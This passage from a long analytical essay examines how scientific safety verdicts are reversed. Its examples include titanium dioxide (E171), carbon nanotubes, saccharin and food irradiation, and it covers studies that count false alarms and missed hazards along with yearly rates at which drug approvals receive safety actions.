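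| How much enters the body? | Little, but it may accumulate | Very little |
| Does it cause precancerous changes in the colon? | It may, if dispersed in liquid | Feeding studies found none |
| Does it damage DNA? | Cannot rule it out | No convincing evidence, but the tests have limits |
| What is a safe daily intake? | Unable to set one | No numerical limit needed |

The committees differ most over which particles to test. The UN committee set aside studies of engineered nanoparticles because these are made differently from E171 and are generally much smaller than its particles. It argued that tests on E171 itself should reveal any danger from its smallest particles, because E171 contains them. Health Canada and Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ) reached similar conclusions in 2022. They objected in particular to experiments that used ultrasound to separate (sonicate) the particles,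 because in food the particles stick together. Warheit, a consultant who carried out some of the rat studies he cites, writes in *Safety of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive for humans*, "Humans do not sonicate their food before consumption." *Nano-ghosts*, a 2022 critique, argues that EFSA's assessment was biased towards "nano".

The colon results support this objection. A later study gave rats E171 in their food at more than 20 times Bettini's dose and found no increase in aberrant crypt foci, and the reproduction study found no increase at 100 times the dose. EFSA answered that the first study had methodological limitations and that it was unclear in both how many free nanoparticles had reached the animals' guts. If digestion breaks up the clumps, the ultrasound experiments could be more realistic than they look. This is hard to measure because scientists have no agreed method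 for extracting titanium dioxide particles from food and describing them.

A second disagreement is about how much titanium dioxide accumulates in the body. EFSA put absorption at no more than about 0.5% in mice and estimated that half of the absorbed particles remain after 200 to 450 days. The amount levels off when the body loses as much as it absorbs, which is at about 290 to 650 times the amount absorbed each day. Someone who ate 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day and absorbed 0.5% of it would eventually carry about 1.4 to 3.2 milligrams per kilogram. The UN committee cites a rat study that put absorption below 0.00075%. At that rate, the same person would carry less than 0.005 milligrams per kilogram.

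Autopsy measurements fit the lower figure better. Eight of 30 livers from adults aged 56 to 104 had no detectable titanium, and the others had 0.02 to 0.09 milligrams per kilogram, even though the liver is one of the organs where particles collect. People do absorb some titanium. In two of the three volunteer studies that WHO describes, blood titanium rose after people swallowed capsules containing the pigment.

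The two sides describe the DNA damage similarly but differ over how it arises. An expert panel commissioned by the pigment manufacturers reviewed 192 sets of results and judged 34 reliable and relevant enough to use. Ten of these showed broken DNA or damaged chromosomes, and none showed gene mutations, which matches EFSA's description. In all ten, the cells or tissues also showed signs such as inflammation, chemical stress or cell death. The panel inferred that the particles harm cells first and that the DNA damage follows. If so, there should be a threshold, because a dose too small to stress the cells would not damage their DNA. The EU's scientific committee on cosmetics had also considered a threshold plausible in 2020. EFSA thought that several mechanisms might operate at once and that their relative importance was unknown.

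The usual tests cannot easily settle the dispute over titanium dioxide. The UN committee noted that these tests, designed for ordinary chemicals, may need changes for particles that barely dissolve. One standard test uses bacteria, which cannot take the particles in. A negative result in an animal may mean only that the particles never reached the tissue examined.

### The British review and the current rules

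The Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on the safety of Titanium Dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive* (2024) is the most detailed of the national reviews. EFSA had said it could not set a safe daily intake, but the British committee set one of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It divided the highest dose in the reproduction study, 1,000 milligrams per kilogram, by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and among people.

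For the infants, children and adolescents who eat the most E171, estimated intakes were 1.3 to 2.6 times that limit. The committee still judged a risk to health unlikely. Its estimates assumed that every food in the relevant categories contained the colour at the maximum reported level, which is surely wrong, and the true no-effect dose may be above the highest dose tested.

A sister committee, the Committee on Mutagenicity, screened the DNA studies that EFSA had cited, along with newer ones, for its *Statement on the COM assessment of in vitro and in vivo genotoxicity*. It found little evidence of DNA damage in the few well-conducted studies and considered the risk from food low. But it found no high-quality study that followed international guidelines and properly described the nano-sized fraction of E171, so it thought a definitive assessment was difficult.

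The two British committees and EFSA recognised much the same gap in the evidence, but EFSA required enough evidence to rule out DNA damage, while the British committees asked whether there was good evidence of a risk. In an interim paper that Warheit quotes, the Committee on Toxicity said it "does not follow the precautionary approach". Germany's risk assessment institute and ANSES supported EFSA, although the German institute said some of the knowledge needed for a final assessment was still missing.

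The committees that disagreed with EFSA are probably right that E171 in an ordinary diet poses little risk, since little of it is absorbed and very high doses had no effects in feeding studies. EFSA is also right that nobody has done the experiments needed to rule out DNA damage, so E171 has not yet been shown to be either a missed hazard or a false alarm.

The legal position differs even within the United Kingdom. E171 was still authorised in Great Britain when the committee reported in October 2024, but manufacturers in Northern Ireland, where the EU rule applies, have not been allowed to use it since August 2022. *Concerns raised over food safety in new UK-EU pact* (Grylls, 2026) reports that Britain and the EU concluded an agreement on food, animal and plant health rules on 20 November 2026. If the agreement commits Britain to the EU's list of additives, E171 could lose its authorisation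 there without any British committee changing its view of the science.

In the United States the colour is still legal at up to 1% of a food's weight. Consumer and environmental groups petitioned for a ban in 2023, and CSPI's *Public health groups urge FDA to cancel approval of titanium dioxide* quotes one of them as saying that the law requires a decision within 180 days. The FDA filed the petition on 14 April 2023, so that period ended in October 2023. FDA's *Titanium Dioxide as a Color Additive in Foods* still describes the petition as under review, and in August 2025 the FDA announced that it was taking steps to speed up the review. The same page also says that some of the tests EFSA used involved unrepresentative materials or gave the substance in ways that do not resemble eating.

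### The court case over inhaled titanium dioxide

Inhaled titanium dioxide raises a separate question from titanium dioxide in food, because the particles reach the lungs directly. IARC had already placed inhaled titanium dioxide in Group 2B based on animal studies. In 2016 ANSES proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee favoured a weaker category, suspected carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in October 2019. The classification applied to powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometres.

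Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. In November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification, holding that the Commission had made a "manifest error" in judging whether a key study was reliable and acceptable. France and the Commission appealed, and on 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice (2025) dismissed their appeals.

The dispute was about how densely the particles pack. Titanium dioxide particles form clumps with gaps inside them, so a given weight of dust takes up more room in the lung than the density of the solid would suggest. The Court of Justice held that the General Court had overstepped by deciding whether the chemicals agency's committee had used a suitable density, because that was a scientific question. It still upheld the annulment because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account when it assessed the study.

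The General Court had also found that the Commission had not met the requirement that a classified substance have an intrinsic capacity to cause cancer. The Court of Justice did not examine this point because the first ground was enough. Its judgment therefore does not settle whether inhaled titanium dioxide can cause cancer, and it does not affect the ban on E171. By the definitions used here, the annulment is an official reversal towards "safe", just over three years after the classification. It falls well short of Hansen and Tickner's test for a false alarm, because the courts found a fault in the assessment and no new study showed that the dust was harmless.

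### Carbon nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, and multi-walled ones are several cylinders nested together. Some are long, thin and slow to break down, the combination that makes asbestos dangerous. Osmond-McLeod, Poland and colleagues (2011) note in *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres* that some types clearly match asbestos in length and proportions, but that scientists had only recently begun to study how long they last in the body.

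In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues tested the comparison by injecting multi-walled nanotubes or asbestos into the abdomens of mice. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* gives the nanotube dose as 50 micrograms per mouse. Within a week the long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas, which are small clusters of immune cells, on the lining of the diaphragm. Long asbestos fibres had a similar effect, but short nanotubes did not. The experiment was too brief to show whether the inflammation would last or lead to mesothelioma.

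Other studies from about the same time seemed to conflict. Takagi and colleagues found mesothelioma in mice after injecting nanotubes, but they used 60 times Poland's dose and mice with a genetic defect that makes tumours more likely. Sakamoto and colleagues found it in rats within 40 weeks at a lower dose than Takagi's. Muller and colleagues found none in rats after two years, even at doses of 2 to 20 milligrams. Length can explain much of the difference, because Muller's nanotubes were under one micrometre long and, going by Poland's results, nanotubes that short should cause little harm.

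Later experiments strengthened the case against long nanotubes. *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma* reports that long nanotubes injected into the space around the lungs caused mesothelioma in 10 to 25% of mice, compared with 9% for asbestos. When researchers delivered multi-walled nanotubes through the windpipe, 16% of rats developed mesothelioma after about two years. This result matters more for workers because the nanotubes entered through the airways, although receiving a dose of liquid in the windpipe is still unlike breathing dust. The injection results are also hard to dismiss as a reaction to any foreign particle. Rittinghausen, Hackbarth and colleagues (2014) point out in *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* that durable granular dusts had never caused tumours in such tests on rats.

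In 2014, IARC placed one carbon nanotube product, MWCNT-7, in Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic to humans) and the other carbon nanotubes in Group 3 (not classifiable). Barbarino and Giordano (2021) take that evaluation as their starting point in *Assessment of the Carcinogenicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Respiratory System*. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Nanotubes*, also single out MWCNT-7 and suggest that knowing which features are harmful could help manufacturers design safer nanotubes. As with glass wool, a single verdict on all carbon nanotubes would have been too broad.

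The warning about nanotubes came early in their commercial life, only six years before the classification. Studies of workers cannot yet confirm or refute the warning. They have mostly been small and have looked for early signs of harm, such as markers of inflammation in the blood. Companies have made nanotubes in large quantities for only about two decades, and asbestos cancers typically take longer than that to appear.

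## Counting missed hazards and false alarms across many substances

It is too early to tell whether the warning about carbon nanotubes was right, and even a settled case is little evidence of how often such warnings are right. Several researchers have therefore compared many cases. Their counts differ widely, partly because some researchers started from known failures, others from complaints about over-regulation, and others from public controversies. Programmes that re-examine every substance in a class come closer to measuring the true rate, but many substances leave the market before anyone assesses them.

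### The "Late lessons" volumes

The European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001, with 14 case studies and 12 general lessons. The second volume added 20 new case studies in 2013, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the first volume's editors asked its authors when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators then did or failed to do. They also asked what the consequences cost and what others could learn from them.

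The European Environment Agency chose the first volume's cases partly to interest readers on both sides of the Atlantic, which does not produce a representative sample. Three chapters dealt mainly with North American experience of Great Lakes pollution, the solvent benzene, and DES, a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women. Three more covered matters on which Europe and North America disagreed, including asbestos and growth hormones for livestock.

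All 14 cases in the first volume were missed hazards. The editors had invited industry to suggest false alarms, but no suitable examples emerged. Like the second volume, the first therefore can't show how often safety verdicts fail.

The collection helps to separate two kinds of failure. The European Environment Agency concluded that some of the harm could not have been foreseen, but that in other cases people clearly ignored early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones. The 1930 verdict on CFCs is a failure of the first kind, and the long defence of leaded petrol is one of the second.

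### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation say that it produces many false alarms. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner gathered 88 cases that someone had described as false alarms for their 2007 paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Four works, most of them critical of health scares, supplied the majority of the cases. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second "Late lessons" volume lists all 88.

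The researchers then compared each claim with current scientific opinion. They looked first for reviews by international panels, then by national agencies, and turned to journal articles only if they found neither. When expert bodies disagreed, the researchers rejected the claim of a false alarm unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement that supported the claim.

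| Category | Meaning | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain, ozone depletion, mercury in fish |
| "The jury is still out" | Uncertain or disputed evidence | 32 | Mobile phones, cyclamate sweeteners |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked another | 7 | Nuclear power |
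| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | Regulators acted, and the suspected risk was absent | 4 | Saccharin |

Nitrites show why Hansen and Tickner separated trade-offs from false alarms. These preservatives prevent botulism, an often fatal type of food poisoning, but they can react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture kept nitrites legal, required smaller amounts and made producers add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. The danger was real enough for producers to reduce it, though critics called the episode a baseless scare.

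Some unregulated alarms were clearly wrong. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and many British parents stopped vaccinating their children. Large studies later found no link. The case does not count as a false alarm here because health agencies never restricted the vaccine and kept recommending it. A count of false regulations can therefore leave out much of the damage false warnings do.

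### The four accepted cases

Two of the four accepted cases did not concern the safety of a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, to destroy much of the harvest, and decided that more maize should be planted. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

The other case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one died. The strain resembled the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918–1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. A member of the government's advisory committee suggested storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the committee did not seriously discuss this.

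The epidemic never came, and the vaccine itself had a missed hazard. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated.

Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects, fits the definition of a false alarm better. The FDA approved irradiated canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew its approval in 1968, after a review found harmful effects in animals, including fewer surviving offspring. In 1981 WHO concluded that food treated with doses below 10 kilograys was safe. The FDA allowed irradiation of spices in 1983 and later of many other foods.

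Even here the evidence had gaps. The FDA reviewed more than 400 animal studies and found only five sound enough to support safety on their own. Toxicologists normally create a safety margin by giving animals far more of a substance than people would consume. They could not do this with irradiated food, because the animals refused to eat food treated with very high doses of radiation. Hansen and Tickner accept the case only for consumers, because expert panels have consistently agreed since the early 1980s. They found no comparable evidence about the safety of workers who irradiate food.

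### Saccharin

Chemists discovered saccharin, a sweetener with no calories, in 1879. By the mid-1970s it was the only such sweetener on sale in the United States, because the FDA had banned cyclamates. In 1977 a Canadian government study reported bladder tumours in male rats whose diet was 5% saccharin. For an adult rat that is roughly 2,500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, far more than any person would eat.

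The FDA proposed a ban on saccharin that year under the Delaney Clause, the rule that later ended the authorisation of Red No. 3. Diabetics and dieters protested, and in November 1977 Congress stopped the agency from imposing the ban and instead required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress repeatedly extended this arrangement.

Later evidence weakened the case against saccharin. In 1980 the US National Cancer Institute published a study of about 3,000 patients with bladder cancer and nearly twice as many people without it. Users of artificial sweeteners had no higher risk overall. An observational study of this size could still have missed a small effect, and few participants had used sweeteners heavily for several decades.

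Experiments on rats then suggested how the tumours formed. Very high doses of sodium saccharin change a rat's urine, causing tiny crystals of calcium phosphate to form. The crystals injure the lining of the bladder, and its cells multiply to repair the damage. Prolonged cell division gives more opportunities for a cancerous mutation. Human urine contains much less of the protein that helps the crystals form, and people consume far less saccharin, so the crystals should not form in people. Because saccharin does not damage DNA directly, a dose too small to form crystals should cause no tumours.

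The FDA withdrew its proposed ban on saccharin in 1991. IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", to Group 3 in 1999, and the US government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. Congress repealed the warning label that December, 23 years after imposing it.

Hansen and Tickner think the label was reasonable in 1977, since nobody could then have known that the mechanism was peculiar to rats. They also note that a minority of scientists still disagree. But the case counts against their suggestion that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. Swine flu was recognised as a false alarm within a year, but irradiation took about 15 years and saccharin more than 20. The delay probably did consumers little harm, because saccharin stayed on sale throughout.

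### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to test precaution against experience but argued that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as "real". In his view, they had sometimes treated the cautious upper limits that regulators use for planning as true values. They had also treated disputed statistical associations as causes, and the lack of a known safe threshold as a sign of danger. In another of his examples, dioxin, they had relied on assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

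Some of the 28 "real" cases support this criticism. The list includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the FDA regards as generally safe. It also includes acid rain, which shows that a hazard can count as "real" even if people exaggerated it. A US government programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests at high elevations in the east, but that most forests were not known to be suffering.

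Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal. In their later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers using the same definitions might sort the cases differently. They say they tried to make their judgments open enough for others to repeat. Given how many cases they examined, they remain confident that most of the alleged false alarms were wrongly labeled as such.

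Cox's point is a good one, but it changes the number of false alarms less than it may seem. A risk without good evidence should count as unsettled until somebody shows with high confidence that it is absent. The standards of proof are therefore unequal, and proof of absence is hard to obtain. By 2013, IARC had placed only one substance in its group for agents that are probably not carcinogenic.

The result depends much more on the 32 cases where "the jury is still out":

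| Treatment of the 32 unsettled cases | False alarms | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, as Hansen and Tickner do | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Leave them out | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Leave them out and compare false alarms only with real risks | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Count half of them as false alarms | 20 | 88 | 23% |
| Count all of them as false alarms | 36 | 88 | 41% |

The last figure is certainly too high. Some of the unsettled cases, such as the idea that night-lights cause leukaemia, seem never to have led to any regulation. Others, including the scares about Teflon and about bisphenol A in baby bottles, now look better founded. In 2023 IARC classified PFOA, a chemical once used to make Teflon, as carcinogenic to humans, and in December 2024 the EU banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food. Mobile phones now look less likely to be harmful, because a review commissioned by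 WHO found in 2024 that they probably do not increase the risk of brain cancer.

The 88 cases are complaints about regulation, so 5% is the share of complaints that survived examination. Critics had every reason to choose their best examples, which makes it notable that so few held up. But none of these percentages measures how often precautionary rules prove unnecessary, because the total number of such rules is unknown and there may be other false alarms that nobody wrote about.

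Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not prevent precautionary action, but the evidence does not quite support this. They suggest that false alarms are rare partly because courts, cost-benefit tests and pressure from industry make regulators wait for strong evidence. If regulators acted on weaker evidence, they would presumably miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms, and a count of false alarms under the old rules cannot show how many more.

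### Counting warnings instead of complaints

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer list of 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which Edward Lawless had identified. Decades later, Mazur checked which warnings had been right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not. The share of false warnings was therefore 42%, about nine times the share in the study of 88 cases.

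Much of this difference comes from what each study counted. Mazur included any prominent warning, whereas Hansen and Tickner included only those that a regulator had acted on. They also disagreed with Mazur on individual cases, accepting none of the seven alleged false alarms they attributed to him. They classified two as real risks, two as unregulated alarms, and the other three in three different categories. Mazur's 31 cases also include only controversies that attracted wide attention, so they leave out quiet warnings and hazards that nobody noticed.

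Mazur found that true and false warnings usually looked different from the start. Warnings were more likely to be true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from officials or campaigners, and if they appeared when few other health threats were in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. These patterns are only a rough guide. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT was one of the most important of the period, but she wrote as a journalist and a citizen, soon after the public heard about thalidomide.

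Even a complete list of warnings would leave out hazards that studies had failed to detect. In *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, Blair, Saracci and colleagues (2009) explain why studies of people's health often miss hazards. They were responding to a claim, supported by a few examples, that such studies are especially prone to false alarms. Blair and colleagues compared this reasoning to tossing a coin 100 times, getting more heads than tails and concluding that the coin is biased.

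Errors in measuring exposure are a common cause of missed hazards. Suppose 20% of workers face a hazard that raises their risk of lung cancer by half, and researchers classify 80% of exposed and 80% of unexposed workers correctly. The group labelled "exposed" then contains 16% of the workforce who are exposed and another 16% who are not, so its average risk is 1.25 times normal. The group labelled "unexposed" includes the remaining 4% who were exposed, so its average risk is about 1.03 times normal. The study would show an increase of only about 21%, which researchers could easily attribute to chance or smoking.

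Broad exposure categories can hide a danger in the same way. The lung cancer death rate was 1.7 times the expected rate among everyone who had ever worked in the coke plant of a steel mill, but ten times the expected rate among men who had worked on top of the ovens for at least five years.

Scientists are also less likely to repeat a study that finds no risk. A report linking coffee with pancreatic cancer prompted several further studies, which failed to confirm the link, but a study that wrongly finds no risk may prompt none. Known errors are therefore a biased sample of all errors, and missed hazards are probably undercounted more than false alarms.

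### Re-examining whole classes

Reassessing every product in a class avoids selecting only memorable cases. The EU's review of older pesticides, described in the first section, is the largest example with a clear count. About two thirds of the roughly 1,000 substances left the market without a full assessment.

Among the roughly 320 pesticides that received a full assessment, 22% failed. It is hard to say how the dropped pesticides would have done. The failure rate for the whole class would be about 7% if all of them would have passed, and about 75% if all of them would have failed. Many probably earned too little to justify the cost of new studies, but companies also had less reason to pay for studies they expected to go badly.

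The review also began with pesticides already on sale, so it could find missed hazards but not substances that governments had banned unnecessarily.

The EU's re-evaluation of food additives has led to far fewer removals. A 2010 regulation required EFSA to reassess every additive authorised before 20 January 2009, more than 300 in all, and most have kept their authorisation. Few have been banned on safety grounds. The EU suspended the dye Red 2G in 2007 because the body converts it to a substance that causes cancer in animals, and it banned titanium dioxide (E171) in 2022. Brown FK, a dye for kippers, lost its authorisation because EFSA found the data too poor to reach a conclusion and the food industry no longer used it.

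Smaller revisions have both tightened and loosened limits on additives. In 2009 EFSA lowered the acceptable daily intake of three colours, including sunset yellow, whose limit fell from 2.5 to 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. In 2014, with new data, it raised that limit to 4 milligrams. As with drugs, the number of reversals depends heavily on whether such changes count.

IARC's record is different because the agency grades evidence that something causes cancer and does not declare products safe. In 2008 and 2009 it re-examined the more than 100 agents it had already classified as carcinogenic to humans and downgraded none of them. This stability is to be expected, since this classification requires the strongest evidence.

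Judgments based on weaker evidence have changed in both directions. Saccharin and the insulation wools moved to Group 3, while the solvent trichloroethylene moved from "probably carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic" in 2012. IARC moved the plastic softener DEHP, one of Hansen and Tickner's unsettled cases, from Group 2B to Group 3 in 2000 because it judged that the mechanism behind DEHP's liver tumours in rodents did not apply to people. It returned DEHP to Group 2B in 2011. These examples do not give a rate either, because IARC tends to re-examine an agent when important new evidence appears.

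## How long the verdicts lasted and what overturned them

How long a safety verdict lasts depends on how soon somebody finds evidence against it and how soon a regulator then acts. The table compares nine verdicts whose dates are fairly clear, with intervals given in years from the verdict. The last three rows are reversals towards "safe".

| Verdict and its basis | First contrary evidence | Reversal | End of use | Decisive evidence | What failed |
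|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1926: tests on 252 working men | 39 | 48 | 70 (US), 95 (world) | Measured lead levels and a more precautionary law | People studied, scale of use, standard of proof |
| CFCs, 1930: tests for poison and fire | 44 | 48 | 66–80 (most production) | Theoretical prediction, then measurement | Harms considered, scale of use |
| Thalidomide, 1957: overdose tests on mice, 300 patients | 2.5 | 3 | 4 (main markets) | Case reports | People studied, harms considered |
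| Titanium dioxide in food (E171), 1969: absorption and toxicity studies | 48 | 50 | 53 (EU only) | Changed test standards | Standard of proof |
| Hormones to protect the heart, 1992: observational studies | 6 | 10 | Still used for symptoms | Randomised trial | Standard of proof |
| Rofecoxib, 1999: approval trials | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | Randomised trial | Length of exposure |
| Saccharin a cancer risk, 1977: rats on very high doses | 3 | 14 | – | Laboratory work on the mechanism | People studied (rats stood in for them) |
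| Glass wool a possible carcinogen, 1988: fibres implanted or injected in rats | under 13 | 13 | – | Better inhalation tests | Standard of proof |
| Boxed warning on all menopausal oestrogens, 2003: one trial, mostly of women over 60 | 4 | 23 | – | Re-analysis by age | People studied |

The first interval ends with Clair Patterson's 1965 paper for leaded petrol, and with the French rat study of 2017 for E171.

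In most of these cases the original findings are still correct. CFC-12 is not poisonous in a kitchen, and very large doses of saccharin do cause tumours in male rats. The mistake was to extend such findings to other people, other harms or much wider use. Thalidomide is an exception, because the mice had absorbed too little of the drug for their survival to be much evidence that it was safe.

These verdicts are well known because they failed or came into dispute, so averaging the intervals would not show how long a verdict typically lasts. The last column also can't show which gaps in the evidence are the most dangerous, because many verdicts that still stand rest on short studies of healthy adults too.

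The intervals also depend on which verdict they are measured from. A second American committee renewed the verdict on leaded petrol in 1959. Contrary evidence appeared six years after that renewal, and the reversal came almost 15 years after it.

### Which evidence came early and which moved regulators

Case reports tend to be the first evidence when a harm is rare and striking, as with thalidomide. The European Environment Agency describes three similar episodes involving the hormone DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. In each, regulators acted promptly after four to seven cases of very rare cancers or, for DBCP, of reduced sperm counts. Such a small number of cases can be persuasive only if almost none would occur without the product.

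Researchers seldom follow up on case reports. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a survey of 63 suspected side effects that medical journals had described in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Regulators still rely on case reports more than on any other kind of evidence when they withdraw drugs, though often together with stronger kinds. Onakpoya and colleagues also cite a study in which case reports contributed to 18 of 19 withdrawals between 2002 and 2011, and randomised trials to 12.

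Randomised trials settled the questions about rofecoxib and hormone therapy, but they came later and partly by luck. Merck ran its two main rofecoxib trials for other reasons, to study stomach damage and colon polyps. Trials are also impossible for many products. It would be unethical, for example, to assign children to breathe lead.

Population studies often appeared too late to prompt the first restrictions. Herbert Needleman's study of children's teeth came out after the United States had limited lead, and some of the most convincing evidence was the fall in blood lead after those limits. Onakpoya and colleagues report that asthma deaths in New Zealand also fell markedly after the asthma drug fenoterol left the market. A rare muscle and blood disorder became much less common after regulators withdrew L-tryptophan in 1989. Such declines are good evidence of cause and effect, but they can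 be observed only after someone has acted on weaker evidence.

Laboratory work and theory can reveal a danger before anyone falls ill. Rowland and Molina's calculation about CFCs led to a US ban on most CFC sprays within four years, before any loss of ozone had been measured. Among drugs, Onakpoya and colleagues found that 49 of 462 withdrawals (11%) were based on animal studies. But regulators act less readily on predictions when doing so is expensive, and CFC refrigerants were still sold long after the ozone hole appeared.

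Direct measurement was more persuasive, but it wasn't possible for CFCs until James Lovelock invented his detector, or for lead until Patterson obtained uncontaminated samples. This is probably much of the reason contrary evidence took four decades to appear in both cases.

When test standards change, the timing of a reversal depends on when regulators decide to review old verdicts. EFSA's new guidance on nanoparticles did more than any newly discovered illness to end the use of E171 in Europe. Better inhalation tests similarly cleared insulation glass wool. A new standard can therefore overturn a safety verdict on a product that has harmed nobody, or clear a product that looked dangerous in a poor test.

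### Yearly reversal rates for drugs

Studies that follow every approved drug forward avoid the selection problem, and their results can be turned into yearly rates. If a share p of verdicts has been reversed after t years, and the rate λ is constant, then

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

and half of the verdicts will have been reversed after ln 2 / λ years, or about 0.69/λ.

Downing and colleagues estimate that 30.8% of new drugs had a safety action within ten years. That works out to a rate of 3.7% a year, at which half of all approvals would be affected after about 19 years. Healio (2017) gives a margin of error of 25.1 to 37.5% for the ten-year share, so the yearly rate could be from 2.9 to 4.7%, and the time until half are affected from 15 to 24 years.

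| What counts as a reversal | Share affected | Constant yearly rate | Half affected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal (Lasser and colleagues) | 4% in 25 years | 0.16% | over 400 years |
| Boxed warning or withdrawal (Lasser and colleagues) | 20% in 25 years | 0.9% | 78 years |
| The same, drugs approved before the 1992 fee law | 21.2% in 16 years | 1.5% | 47 years |
| The same, drugs approved after it | 26.7% in 16 years | 1.9% | 36 years |
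| Boxed warning, withdrawal or safety communication (Downing and colleagues) | 30.8% in 10 years | 3.7% | 19 years |

Minor revisions are far more frequent. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a study of 382 drugs in which labels had 0.68 safety-related changes per year for drugs given ordinary approval (about one every 18 months) and 0.94 for those given faster approval (about one every 13 months).

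The median time to a first action in Downing's study was 4.2 years, but like the medians for the invented products, it excludes verdicts that still stand. Counting only the affected drugs makes approvals seem to last about a quarter as long as they do.

In the same data, the rate was not constant. At a steady 3.7% a year, about three quarters of the first actions should have come within eight years. According to PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, which reproduces the abstract, the middle half came between 2.5 and 6.0 years after approval. So three quarters of the 71 affected drugs, or about 24% of all 222, had their first action within six years. This implies a rate of roughly 4.6% a year for the first six years and 2.3% for the next four. If the lower rate continued, half of the approvals would be affected after about 24 years instead of 19.

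Withdrawals are even more concentrated near the start. Half of those in Lasser's study came within two years of approval, so the rate was about 0.7% a year in those two years and about 0.1% a year afterwards. The "over 400 years" in the table extrapolates far beyond the data and is not a forecast.

In the longer follow-up of American drugs, half of the boxed warnings came after the drug had been on the market for more than 12 years. But of the 37 cancer drugs that Stefanovski and colleagues followed for at least ten years, only two gained a new boxed warning five or more years after approval. Nine of the 37 gained a less serious warning after more than ten years.

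The average reversal rate can fall over time even if no individual verdict becomes less likely to be reversed. Suppose half of all verdicts have a yearly reversal rate of 8% and the other half 1%. The average starts at 4.5% and falls to about 2.4% after twenty years, because most of the fragile verdicts have already been reversed. Age is still useful evidence, since a verdict that has survived for twenty years is more likely to belong to the sturdier half.

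That reasoning fails if the harm takes decades to appear or nobody can detect it. The reversal rate over the first forty years of CFC use would have been zero. Growing use can also make an old verdict riskier to rely on, as it did for leaded petrol. Verdicts on similar products can fail together, as they did when six blood-pressure drugs gained the same warning in the same year, so a portfolio of such products is less secure than the average reversal rate suggests.

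### Delay in discovery and delay in action

The time to reversal is the wait for contrary evidence plus the wait for an official response. The wait for evidence took up 39 of the 48 years for petrol and 44 of the 48 for CFCs. In the two best-dated reversals towards "safe", the official response took longer than the evidence. Evidence in favour of saccharin appeared after three years, but the FDA took another 11 to withdraw its proposed ban. The re-analysis of hormone therapy came after four years, and the change to the warning took about 19 more. Regulators may feel less urgency about lifting a warning when the product remains on sale, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

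Dangerous drugs can also be slow to leave the market. Onakpoya and colleagues found that of 81 drugs launched after 1950 and later withdrawn because of deaths, 38% were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 15% in the second year, and 47% later. For newer drugs, the first death was reported sooner after launch, but the time from that report to withdrawal did not consistently get shorter.

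Drugs that killed at normal doses left the market an average of four years after the first reported death, while drugs that killed by overdose took 13. Regulators may have blamed overdose deaths on misuse, or thought that doctors could prevent them.

Countries also respond differently to the same evidence. A doctor reported the first death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952, but no country withdrew it until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it a second time in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

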